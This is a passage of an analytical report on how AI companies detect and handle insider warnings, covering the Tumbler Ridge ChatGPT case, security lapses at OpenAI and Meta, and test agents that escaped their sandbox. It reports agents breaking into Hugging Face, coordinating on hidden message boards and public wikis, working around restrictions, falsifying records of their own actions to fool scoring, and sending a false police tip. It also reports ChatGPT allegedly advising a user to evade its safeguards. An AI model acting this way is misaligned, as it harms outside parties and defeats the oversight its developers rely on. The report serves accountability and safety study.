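It is uncertain whether a call in June would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. Evidence that she was describing gun violence might have persuaded them to do more, or they might have visited again and found no grounds to act. But British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented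 the tragedy" (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

### Who made the decision

The victims' families give a harsher account of the disagreement. They sued OpenAI in April 2026, and one complaint alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Further lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled them (OPB, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

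No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the leadership not only weighed privacy against safety differently but also gave the decision to people whose job was to protect the company's reputation and who had less training in assessing threats. However, the investigators reportedly found that the threat was credible, and OpenAI's rule also required it to be imminent. The leaders could therefore have accepted everything the investigators found and still said that the rule did not require a call, though nothing in OpenAI's description of its threshold suggests that the rule forbade one.

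Outsiders would have to read the attacker's full conversations with ChatGPT to judge whether a sensible reviewer could have dismissed them in June 2025, and they still have little evidence of what was said. When announcing the lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Days later, the magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of the conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, according to *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

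Any of the dozen employees could in principle have called the police without the company's permission, but they would have had to reveal a stranger's private conversations based on a judgement that their leaders rejected. Whistleblower laws are generally written for people who report their employer's wrongdoing, and they might not protect someone who reported a customer. The people who described the debate to the newspaper did so after the attack, too late for their information to do more than explain the failure.

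### How the three disputes differ

| | Copilot Designer | GPT-4o update | Tumbler Ridge account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence staff held | More than 200 images | A feeling that the model was slightly off | Several days of violent conversations |
| Who else could have found it | Anyone with the app | Any user, after the release | Almost nobody |
| Was a rule broken? | No regulator has said so | Flattery went against OpenAI's guidelines, but no rule blocked the release | OpenAI says its threshold was not met |
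| Why a manager might disagree | Other image generators had faults too | Tests and users favoured the update | Most violent talk comes to nothing |

Companies did not always respond faster when employees had better evidence. Jones had pictures that an outsider could reproduce at home, but Microsoft still took three months to block the prompts. OpenAI's testers had offered almost no evidence of a problem with its update, but users quickly supplied it, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

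These cases are harder to report than the missing approval for the GPT-4 test in India because none of the three groups of employees could point to a clear breach. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not made avoiding it a condition of release. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, Canada's Parliament had not set any clear legal framework for what an AI company must do about conversations like those in the Tumbler Ridge case. An employee who went to a regulator would have been asking it to overrule the company's judgement without a rule to apply.

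Insiders mattered most in the Tumbler Ridge case, where users and journalists had no way to discover the danger themselves. Speaking out would also have been hardest to justify in advance in that case, because the evidence was one person's private messages and the harm might never have happened.

Some conduct in these disputes comes closer to concealment. Microsoft's lawyers made Jones delete his post and, he says, never gave him a reason. They may have had a good one, such as the risk of publicising an unfixed vulnerability. An employee who is overruled and then silenced has something more definite to report than a disagreement, because an outsider can check whether the company suppressed the warning without deciding whether the warning was right.

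### Overruled warnings that never make the news

These three warnings became famous because events seemed to prove them right. When an employee predicts a disaster, a manager disagrees, and the disaster doesn't happen, journalists have no story to write and the employee has little reason to mention the warning again.

Suppose that managers at AI companies overrule 100 warnings, of which 90 are wrong and ten are correct. Five of the correct warnings lead to harm that reaches the news, and journalists hear about only one of the wrong ones. The public then learns of six overruled warnings, five of them correct, and concludes that managers who ignore their staff are nearly always wrong, although these managers were right 90% of the time.

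Managers who judge 90 out of 100 warnings correctly may still not be doing well enough if one of the other ten concerns a mass shooting. But the famous cases can't show how often managers are right, and they leave out the warnings that managers accepted. If OpenAI had held back an earlier update because a tester disliked it, the public would never have used that version and probably wouldn't have heard about the decision. The famous cases can also leave out managers' mistakes, because some correct warnings stay hidden when nobody connects the harm to the company. If people hadn't spoken to the newspaper, the public might have known that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account but not that its staff had argued about calling the police.

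Judging managers fairly would require counting all the warnings, including those about harm that never happened. A company could do this if it logged each warning with the manager's decision and the outcome, but Jones knew of no system at Microsoft that tracked a report about AI from start to finish. Geist proposes that AI companies publish yearly totals of the cases they refer to the authorities, but those totals would not include cases that staff wanted to refer and managers did not.

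In March 2026, Canada's AI minister told Altman that OpenAI should re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Such a review would give something closer to a full count of accounts as alarming as the attacker's. If there were only a handful, the employees who wanted to call the police had identified a rare danger. The leaders' caution in June 2025 would be easier to understand if there were thousands whose owners had harmed nobody.

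## Security lapses at OpenAI and Meta

Security engineers are used to managers overruling them, because almost every precaution costs money or slows somebody down. They know their company's weak defences well, such as a database that too many people can open or an unfixed flaw, because they work with them every day. But they may know nothing about an actual intrusion, because an intruder can copy data without removing anything or leaving any sign that anyone notices.

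### What a thief gains by copying a model

A model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are probably the most valuable thing to steal from an AI company. Training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without paying for the training.

Someone who steals a model also escapes the company's controls. OpenAI could ban the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account because she was using ChatGPT on OpenAI's computers. If a model were stolen, OpenAI couldn't review conversations with the copy or ban anyone from using it. The thief could train the copy further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests, and OpenAI would have no way to take the copy back.

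How much harm a theft would do depends on the model. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* story reprinted by The Star, reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful in someone else's hands. That was reasonable for the models of the time. The danger is greater with a model such as Astra, which OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity in 2026. Whoever stole Astra's weights would have its hacking abilities without OpenAI's safeguards.

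After someone steals a copy of a model's file, the original is still in place and the model works as usual for customers. The only evidence is likely to be in records of who opened the file and how much data left the company's network.

### The break-in at OpenAI

The same *New York Times* story reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Design details are less useful to a thief than model weights, because the thief still has to pay to train a model. They are also harder to protect, because employees have to discuss their work with each other.

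OpenAI's executives told the staff about the break-in at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was acting privately rather than for another country, saw no threat to national security, and did not inform the FBI.

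The executives may have been right about the hacker. But the FBI investigates foreign hackers and could have checked the executives' belief against information a private company doesn't have.

The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months after the meeting, from two people who spoke anonymously. Anyone at the meeting could have told a journalist sooner. They had less reason to do so than the people who tested GPT-4o, because the executives had told both the staff and the board, and it isn't obvious that the company had broken a rule. Most of the staff knew about the break-in only because the executives chose to tell them. If the executives had kept it secret, they and the few people who investigated it might have been the only ones who could report it.

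Outsiders can find some weaknesses without an insider's help. In the same week, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had patched one of its apps to encrypt users' conversations. Anyone who installs an app can examine how it stores data, but outsiders had no legitimate way to inspect the employees' forum.

### A memo to the board and a dismissal

Some employees worried that if one hacker could get in, a foreign government could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo after the break-in. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

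He complained about weak defences, so he didn't have to show that China had stolen anything. His complaint also seems to have had some effect. He later said that the board had "hassled leadership about security" and that the leaders were very unhappy with him for sharing the memo (NDTV). By his account, OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning (Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*) and called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive" (Futurism).

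OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but that it was unclear what they had leaked.

In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a human brain can. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. The company had apparently objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which it considered confidential. Aschenbrenner denied that the document contained sensitive information.

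He also said OpenAI had told him it was firing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that, if true, this sounded like retaliation against a whistleblower. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they "did not lead to his separation".

OpenAI may have had a genuine complaint about the document and still have punished him more harshly because of the memo. His account would be more convincing if it turned out that the company only warned other employees who sent similar drafts to outsiders.

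The reason for his dismissal doesn't show whether OpenAI's security was weak. The company's head of security, Matt Knight, said it had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. In 2024 it set up its Safety and Security Committee, whose members include Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. The memo may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI had other reasons to improve its security, since its models were becoming more valuable.

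### Access to WhatsApp users' data

The best-known recent lawsuit by a security insider at an AI developer concerns a messaging service rather than an AI model. Attaullah Baig joined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in 2021 and says he soon discovered serious security failures. He alleges that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had "unrestricted access to user data", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

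In January 2024 Baig wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its general counsel. He alleged that the company was violating a Federal Trade Commission order, and that its central security team had falsified reports to hide decisions not to fix data leak risks. In November he reported Meta to the SEC, and in December he told Zuckerberg about the report. Meta dismissed him in February 2025, and he sued the company that September.

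Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance and that his claims are distorted. Baig calls himself WhatsApp's former head of security, but a Meta spokesperson said he was a first-level engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer responded by sending journalists emails in which Meta employees had called Baig head of security. A person's title matters less than what they could see, because a junior manager may know more than a director about who can open a database.

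On 23 March 2026 a federal magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, dismissed Baig's suit, which he had brought under the whistleblower protections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but left him free to try again. She found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that he had reported violations of SEC rules, securities fraud or wire fraud (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, adds that his reports did not concern the company's internal accounting controls.

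Meta has asked the judge to permanently dismiss the fourth version of Baig's complaint, arguing that it repeats theories she has already rejected and doesn't show that the managers who allegedly retaliated against him knew about his reports (Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*). She does not appear to have ruled yet.

In March, the court ruled on whether the law protected Baig's reports without deciding whether they were true. More than a year after he sued, no court has determined how many engineers could open users' data. An employee who warned that a model's weights were easy to steal might face the same legal problem, because weak security isn't in itself a fraud on investors.

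### How organisations learn that someone has broken in

Baig and Aschenbrenner complained about weak defences, which they could see in their jobs. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the security company Mandiant, gives figures on how organisations discover actual intrusions. It covers targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025. Some involved ransomware, in which attackers typically lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

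| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Organisations found only 43% of intrusions themselves in 2024, and they have become better at it since. But a spy who wants to keep using a stolen model has no reason to announce the theft, so the cases that attackers revealed are best left out. Outsiders were the first to notice about 40% of the rest (34 / 86).

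The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. According to longform.social, the median was nine days when the organisation found the intrusion itself and 25 when an outsider reported it. The median was 122 days for spies and also for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities and so may already have an employee's access.

Like the fraud studies, Mandiant's figures cover only cases that were discovered, so they probably overstate how well organisations detect intrusions. If one intrusion stayed hidden for every one discovered, organisations would have found only 26% of the total themselves. The median times would also be too short, because they exclude undiscovered intrusions.

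An organisation usually finds an intrusion through its monitoring software or its security team, and most of its staff learn about it only if someone tells them, as at OpenAI. The 52% therefore does not mean that ordinary employees noticed something odd at work.

Even the security team may not be able to find out what an intruder took. Mandiant found that intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed an average of 393 days, while companies commonly keep their logs for only 90. By the time such a company discovers the break-in, it has lost the records of roughly the first 300 days. Some intruders also delete logs, or use stolen passwords so that their activity looks like an employee's. Mandiant warns that a company without good records may have to assume the worst and announce it.

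Suppose a model's weights take up 1,000 gigabytes. An intruder could copy them in 122 days by sending out about eight gigabytes a day, roughly as much as two high-definition films. A company that moves far more data than that every hour might not notice, unless it strictly limited what could leave the computers holding the weights. If the intruder then stayed hidden until day 393, logs that went back 90 days would contain no record of the copying.

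The two people who described the 2023 break-in at OpenAI said the hacker had not reached the systems that held the company's models. They may well be right, but how sure they can be depends on the quality of the logs.

An AI company that relies on its own staff to discover a theft should therefore expect to miss some. It can keep logs for years and store copies where an intruder can't delete them. It also needs a way for outsiders to warn it, since they often notice a theft first. But outsiders need evidence, such as stolen files for sale, and a government that quietly ran a stolen model on its own computers might leave them none. Even the 34% may be too optimistic for this kind of theft.

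Nor does the intruder have to be a person, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents showed.

### What an insider can prove about security

Employees can often prove that a weakness exists. A list of everyone with permission to open a file, a failed security test, or a dated request for a fix that managers refused would each be strong evidence, because an investigator can check it against the company's systems. For example, an investigator with access to WhatsApp's permissions from that time could easily check Baig's claim about the 1,500 engineers by counting the names.

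Insiders also have to explain how they know what they report. In a separate lawsuit, WhatsApp users relied on unnamed whistleblowers to accuse Meta of secretly reading messages it had promised were private. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in July 2026 because the users had not given facts showing how the whistleblowers knew this, according to National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). She also refused to penalise the users for suing. She found that Meta's evidence that it can't read encrypted messages did not "conclusively preclude the possibility" that the whistleblowers were right, Courthouse News reported. The users filed an amended complaint, and in August Meta asked her to dismiss the case permanently (MLex's *Meta says US WhatsApp privacy suit still fails to show access* (2026)).

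One dated document might have helped the users more than several anonymous witnesses did. But an employee who copies such a document risks being fired for leaking it, as the dispute over Aschenbrenner's draft shows.

It is harder to prove how serious a weakness is. Schneier's *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* reports the allegation in Baig's complaint that, by 2024, hackers were causing as many as 400,000 WhatsApp users to lose access to their accounts each day. WhatsApp has more than three billion users, so this is about one in 7,500. Over a year, that rate would produce as many as 146 million lockouts, affecting about one user in twenty if nobody was locked out twice. Meta could accurately cite the daily share, and Baig the yearly one.

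People could argue similarly about the 1,500 engineers' access to users' data. Some of them presumably needed it to fix faults, and a manager could say that none had misused it. A critic could answer that with so many people having access, a thief would be hard to spot. Restricting access would make theft harder, but it would also mean fewer employees could see whether the remaining defences worked.

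Aschenbrenner's warning depended on a prediction about what foreign spies would do. The 2023 break-in gave it some support, because a government could presumably get into a messaging system that a lone hacker had entered. But the break-in didn't show that anyone could reach the model weights, and OpenAI's executives could have known everything he knew and still thought the danger was smaller than he did.

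Publishing a weakness can also help attackers. A security engineer who told a newspaper exactly how to reach a model's weights might cause the theft they were trying to prevent. Companies can exaggerate this danger, since attackers often know about a flaw already. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now begin to exploit software flaws an average of seven days before a fix is available. But that average covers flaws that attackers found, often in widely used products. Attackers have fewer chances to find a mistake in one company's private systems, so publicity could help them more there.

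An insider can often report a security problem without revealing how to exploit it. A statement that the security team asked for a fix in March and managers refused in April is of little use to an attacker who doesn't know which system is involved. A regulator or an embedded evaluator could examine the details in private if they had the expertise and permission to inspect the system. Baig went to the SEC ten months before his lawsuit made his claims public, but the SEC is mainly concerned with what companies tell their investors. Someone worried about the theft of a dangerous model would need to report to a body that could test the defences and insist on repairs.

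## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. The test measured hacking skill, and the agents were looking for a way to cheat on it.

An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so employees should have had their greatest advantage over outsiders in detecting a failure. The earliest evidence of what the model was doing was on OpenAI's own computers.

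### Eight weeks of signs

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August. During training in May, agents began to leave each other messages on an internal server meant only to supply them with software. Many of these agents should have been working alone and without internet access, but by 26 May some had found a way onto the internet. Around that time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the server as a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. In its account of those weeks, OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, how the team interpreted the behaviour or whether the team told anyone.

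On 27 June, security software warned that something was probing OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to agents taking the hacking test and found that the agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop the test.

The agents carried on, and late on 4 July they overloaded the server until it failed. The next day, staff restoring it found that an intruder had gained administrator access, and they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, replaced it with a rebuilt one and cancelled the agents' credentials. OpenAI also told the software's maker about the flaw the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the message board existed, or see why it mattered that the agents were communicating. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

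By the end of 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found evidence that their own agents were the attackers. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

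| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did | Days until it made the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Not known | 55 |
| 27 June | Agents probing the research network | Let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | An intruder in control of a server | Rebuilt the server and resumed testing | 15 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement | Asked about its own data | 4 |
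| 19 July | Strange use of the server's accounts | Stopped the test and investigated | 1 |

The first sighting came about 46 days before the break-in, the June alert 14 days before and the July incident six days before. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days after it began. OpenAI received the alert that led to its discovery after eight days and made the connection after nine. Staff began to shut the test down about five and a half hours after that alert. They could act quickly when they thought a sign was serious, but most of the eight weeks following the first sighting had passed before they did.

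OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Why each sign looked harmless

In June, the staff on duty traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test. This apparently gave them an innocent explanation, since agents taking such a test are expected to hack. They also found the message board, which was harder to explain, but they may have regarded it as another of the tricks the agents were supposed to find.

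The staff who responded on 5 July closed the route they knew about and kept a copy of the evidence, which is much of what a security team should do about a server flaw. But a security engineer is likely to ask how the intruder got in, while a misalignment researcher might have asked why agents that should have been working alone were helping each other. OpenAI later wrote that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take expertise from several teams.

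A company can therefore hold enough evidence to stop a test even if no single team does. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a given test is about to harm an outsider, and that three signs are each five times as likely in a dangerous test as in a harmless one: agents leaving each other notes, agents probing the network, and an intruder controlling a server. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99 and rise fivefold with each sign. A team that knows of one sign should put the chance of harm at about 5%, but someone who knows of all three should put it at about 56%.

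These numbers are invented, and the three signs together would be weaker evidence if they also tended to occur together in harmless tests. But the gap between 5% and 56% shows how much can depend on whether one person hears from all the teams.

Even at a 5% chance of an attack on an outsider, stopping the test is the better choice if the attack would do more than about 20 times as much harm as a pause. A pause loses some computing time and delays the results, while the break-in led OpenAI to shut down the research model, rebuild much of its research infrastructure and delay other training. On these numbers, the decision to continue in June is hard to defend, even given only what the on-call staff knew.

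The detection chain seems to have failed mainly at the recognition step, as it did with the hospital staff who treated infections without reporting them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone kept quiet out of fear.

OpenAI now plans to define which behaviours staff and monitoring software must escalate. Its examples include agents trying to get around boundaries and agents from separate runs coordinating without permission. These definitions would have given the May team a rule to apply. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join the response and who can stop a test.

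### How the two companies matched their evidence

The security software raised the alert on 19 July because the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says this later activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have continued to see itself only as a concerned customer of Hugging Face.

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's online account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its investigators knew an attacker had taken them. The investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same online account. The link became clear when the two companies compared their evidence.

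On 16 July, OpenAI might have been able to connect the attack to its own agents, because it had their messages on its server. Outside investigators estimate that at the height of the attack, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned Hugging Face, so a search for the company's name would probably have found many of them. But somebody would have had to suspect that a test running inside OpenAI was attacking another company, and the leaders who might have ordered such a search had not understood the message board 11 days earlier.

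OpenAI reports in its reconstruction of events that the agents had also used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, during unrelated training. It says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack, and it doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time. An employee who had noticed might have seen sooner why Hugging Face's announcement mattered.

### What the outside investigators could check

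OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

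They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Many recorded in their chain of thought that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one such passage: "This is arguably unauthorized."

An employee who had opened one of these records might have recognised the problem within minutes. The agents posted about 63,000 messages to the board in five days, not counting files. At ten seconds per message, one person would have needed 175 hours, or more than four working weeks, to read them all, but a small sample would have been enough to raise the alarm.

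Wijk and colleagues could not establish which employees had known what. OpenAI set the period of their investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and they worked almost entirely with evidence from 7 July onwards. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at that last week. The sighting in May and the alert on 19 July fell outside the period, and the scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the effectiveness of its safeguards. So independent researchers have checked much of what the agents did, but the account of how staff responded comes from OpenAI. That account includes several facts that embarrass the company, which makes it more believable, but a reader can't tell what it leaves out.

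The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their evidence. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 agent records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI gave them 1,196 records of agents that had used the board. The investigators estimated that the combined set covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week.

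Many of the records were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyse them. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. They did not catch it lying, but they warned that it might have misled them without their noticing.

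This caveat matters less for the figure of about 1,200 agents, which is close to the number of records that a simple text search returned and so probably depends little on the model's judgement. It matters more for the account of why agents joined the attack, because a person or a model had to interpret millions of words of abbreviated reasoning.

The records were not completely reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the test's scoring software rather than people. Staff who rely on such records to detect a model's misconduct can't assume that the model hasn't altered the records.

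OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. They also acknowledged that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern had influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their claims.

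Nine OpenAI researchers spoke in some depth to the investigators, who praised the staff's openness. The dispute over OpenAI's October dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni was partly about contact with METR.

### Fifteen thousand edits to a German wiki

Another group of OpenAI agents had been leaving messages on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can read and edit, but that hardly anyone used by 2026. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents began posting there on 24 May, and that a human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and stopped on 22 June apart from a final burst at the start of July.

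According to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), agents made more than 15,000 edits. They shared ways to cheat on their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. About half of them used names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

The moderator had seen the trace within ten days but had no particular reason to connect it with an AI company's training. A group of outside researchers made that connection, including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd. After the attack on Hugging Face, they searched the internet for signs of other unauthorised agents, and they found the wiki in late August. Reuters published the story on 4 September. Stan (2026) stressed in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*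 that two people had found the edits by searching the open web.

But OpenAI's staff already knew. It is harder to establish when they found out because, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, the company confirmed the incident without giving a date. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", while executives were dealing with the Hugging Face attack. That implies they learned of it in late July or August.

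OpenAI may have known earlier, based on the website's records. Visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses opened the wiki on 21 June, according to the technology site tbreak, and the agents' activity dropped afterwards. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. An internet address doesn't identify the visitor or show what they understood, and the agents might have stopped because their task was over. Still, given the timing, it is fairly likely that somebody at OpenAI knew by 21 June, and Reuters' sources indicate that officials knew by August at the latest.

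If the earlier date is right, insiders discovered the wiki about two months before the outside researchers did, and the company kept it from the public for 75 days. Somebody at OpenAI would also have known, six days before the alert of 27 June, that agents were using a website as a message board. On 27 June, other staff found agents using a server in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers believe the agents on the wiki and those that attacked Hugging Face were separate groups. Anyone who knew about both groups would have had more reason to suspect a general problem with the models.

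Four people told Reuters that OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of such activity, but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. It also said that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in its report on that attack. If the four people are right, the failure came after staff had recognized a possible problem, as it did when warnings about image generators and threatening users were overruled.

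According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it stayed silent because the event resembled cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. The wiki did far less damage than the break-in, but a second, similar case is useful to outsiders because it shows that the behaviour was not limited to one test. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, said it had refused to answer.

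Nolan reported that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union's AI Act may have required it, because the Act gives companies with the most capable models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the worst kind. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. If the incident counted as serious and OpenAI understood it on 21 June, the 15 days would have run out on 6 July.

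Outsiders soon found more cases. Volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were small, and for most of the sites the volunteers could not tell which company had run the agents. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stressed that the affected organisation had discovered the activity and that OpenAI had not reported it.

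### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic disclosed similar behaviour in October 2026. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

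In July, one version of Claude sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Here an outsider, the police, had the evidence from the start but had no obvious way to know that an AI model under test had written the strange message. Anthropic's staff were much better placed to recognise the failure because they could match the message to a record of what Claude had been doing. They still took about two months, during which detectives could have wasted time on the tip if it had looked more plausible.

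The delay matters more when an action causes immediate harm. Nobody seems to have acted on the false tip, so the police could safely learn about it late. But a false emergency call could send officers to someone's home within minutes, and an explanation two months later would do little to help the people living there.

### Whether insiders noticed first

Korbak and colleagues wrote that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else. These four cases support a weaker version of the claim.

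| Case | Earliest known sighting | Who worked out what it was | Who told the public first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An OpenAI team, late May | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help, 20 July | Hugging Face revealed the attack, and OpenAI revealed the cause five days later |
| German wiki | The site's moderator, 2 June | Perhaps OpenAI staff in June; outside researchers in late August | The researchers and Reuters |
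| Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia | Wikimedia |
| Philadelphia tip | The police website, July | Anthropic | Anthropic |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack. They had only fragments of evidence, which did not show that another company was in danger. When Hugging Face reported the attack, OpenAI did not at first realise that it was involved. In the two wiki cases, outsiders told the public before the company did. Anyone outside OpenAI who relied on its employees to warn the public would have heard nothing about the attack until it was over.

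The case still gives some support to insider detection, because insiders had access to records that outsiders lacked. Hugging Face knew that it had been hacked, but OpenAI's staff, with the help of the company's alerts, connected the attack to a particular test within about a day and a half of the last alert. No outsider could have read the agents' logs or chain of thought without OpenAI's permission. The volunteers who searched the web could read the agents' messages but often couldn't find out whose agents had written them. The investigators from METR and Redwood learned much more in six days, using records that OpenAI's staff had collected for them.

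The list of cases also over-represents incidents that affect outsiders, because an agent that breaks into another company or edits a public website leaves evidence that other people can find. An agent that attacks only its developer's computers leaves no such evidence, and the public knows about the trouble on OpenAI's server in May and June only because the company described it. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally. There may be many internal incidents for every one that reaches an outsider's website.

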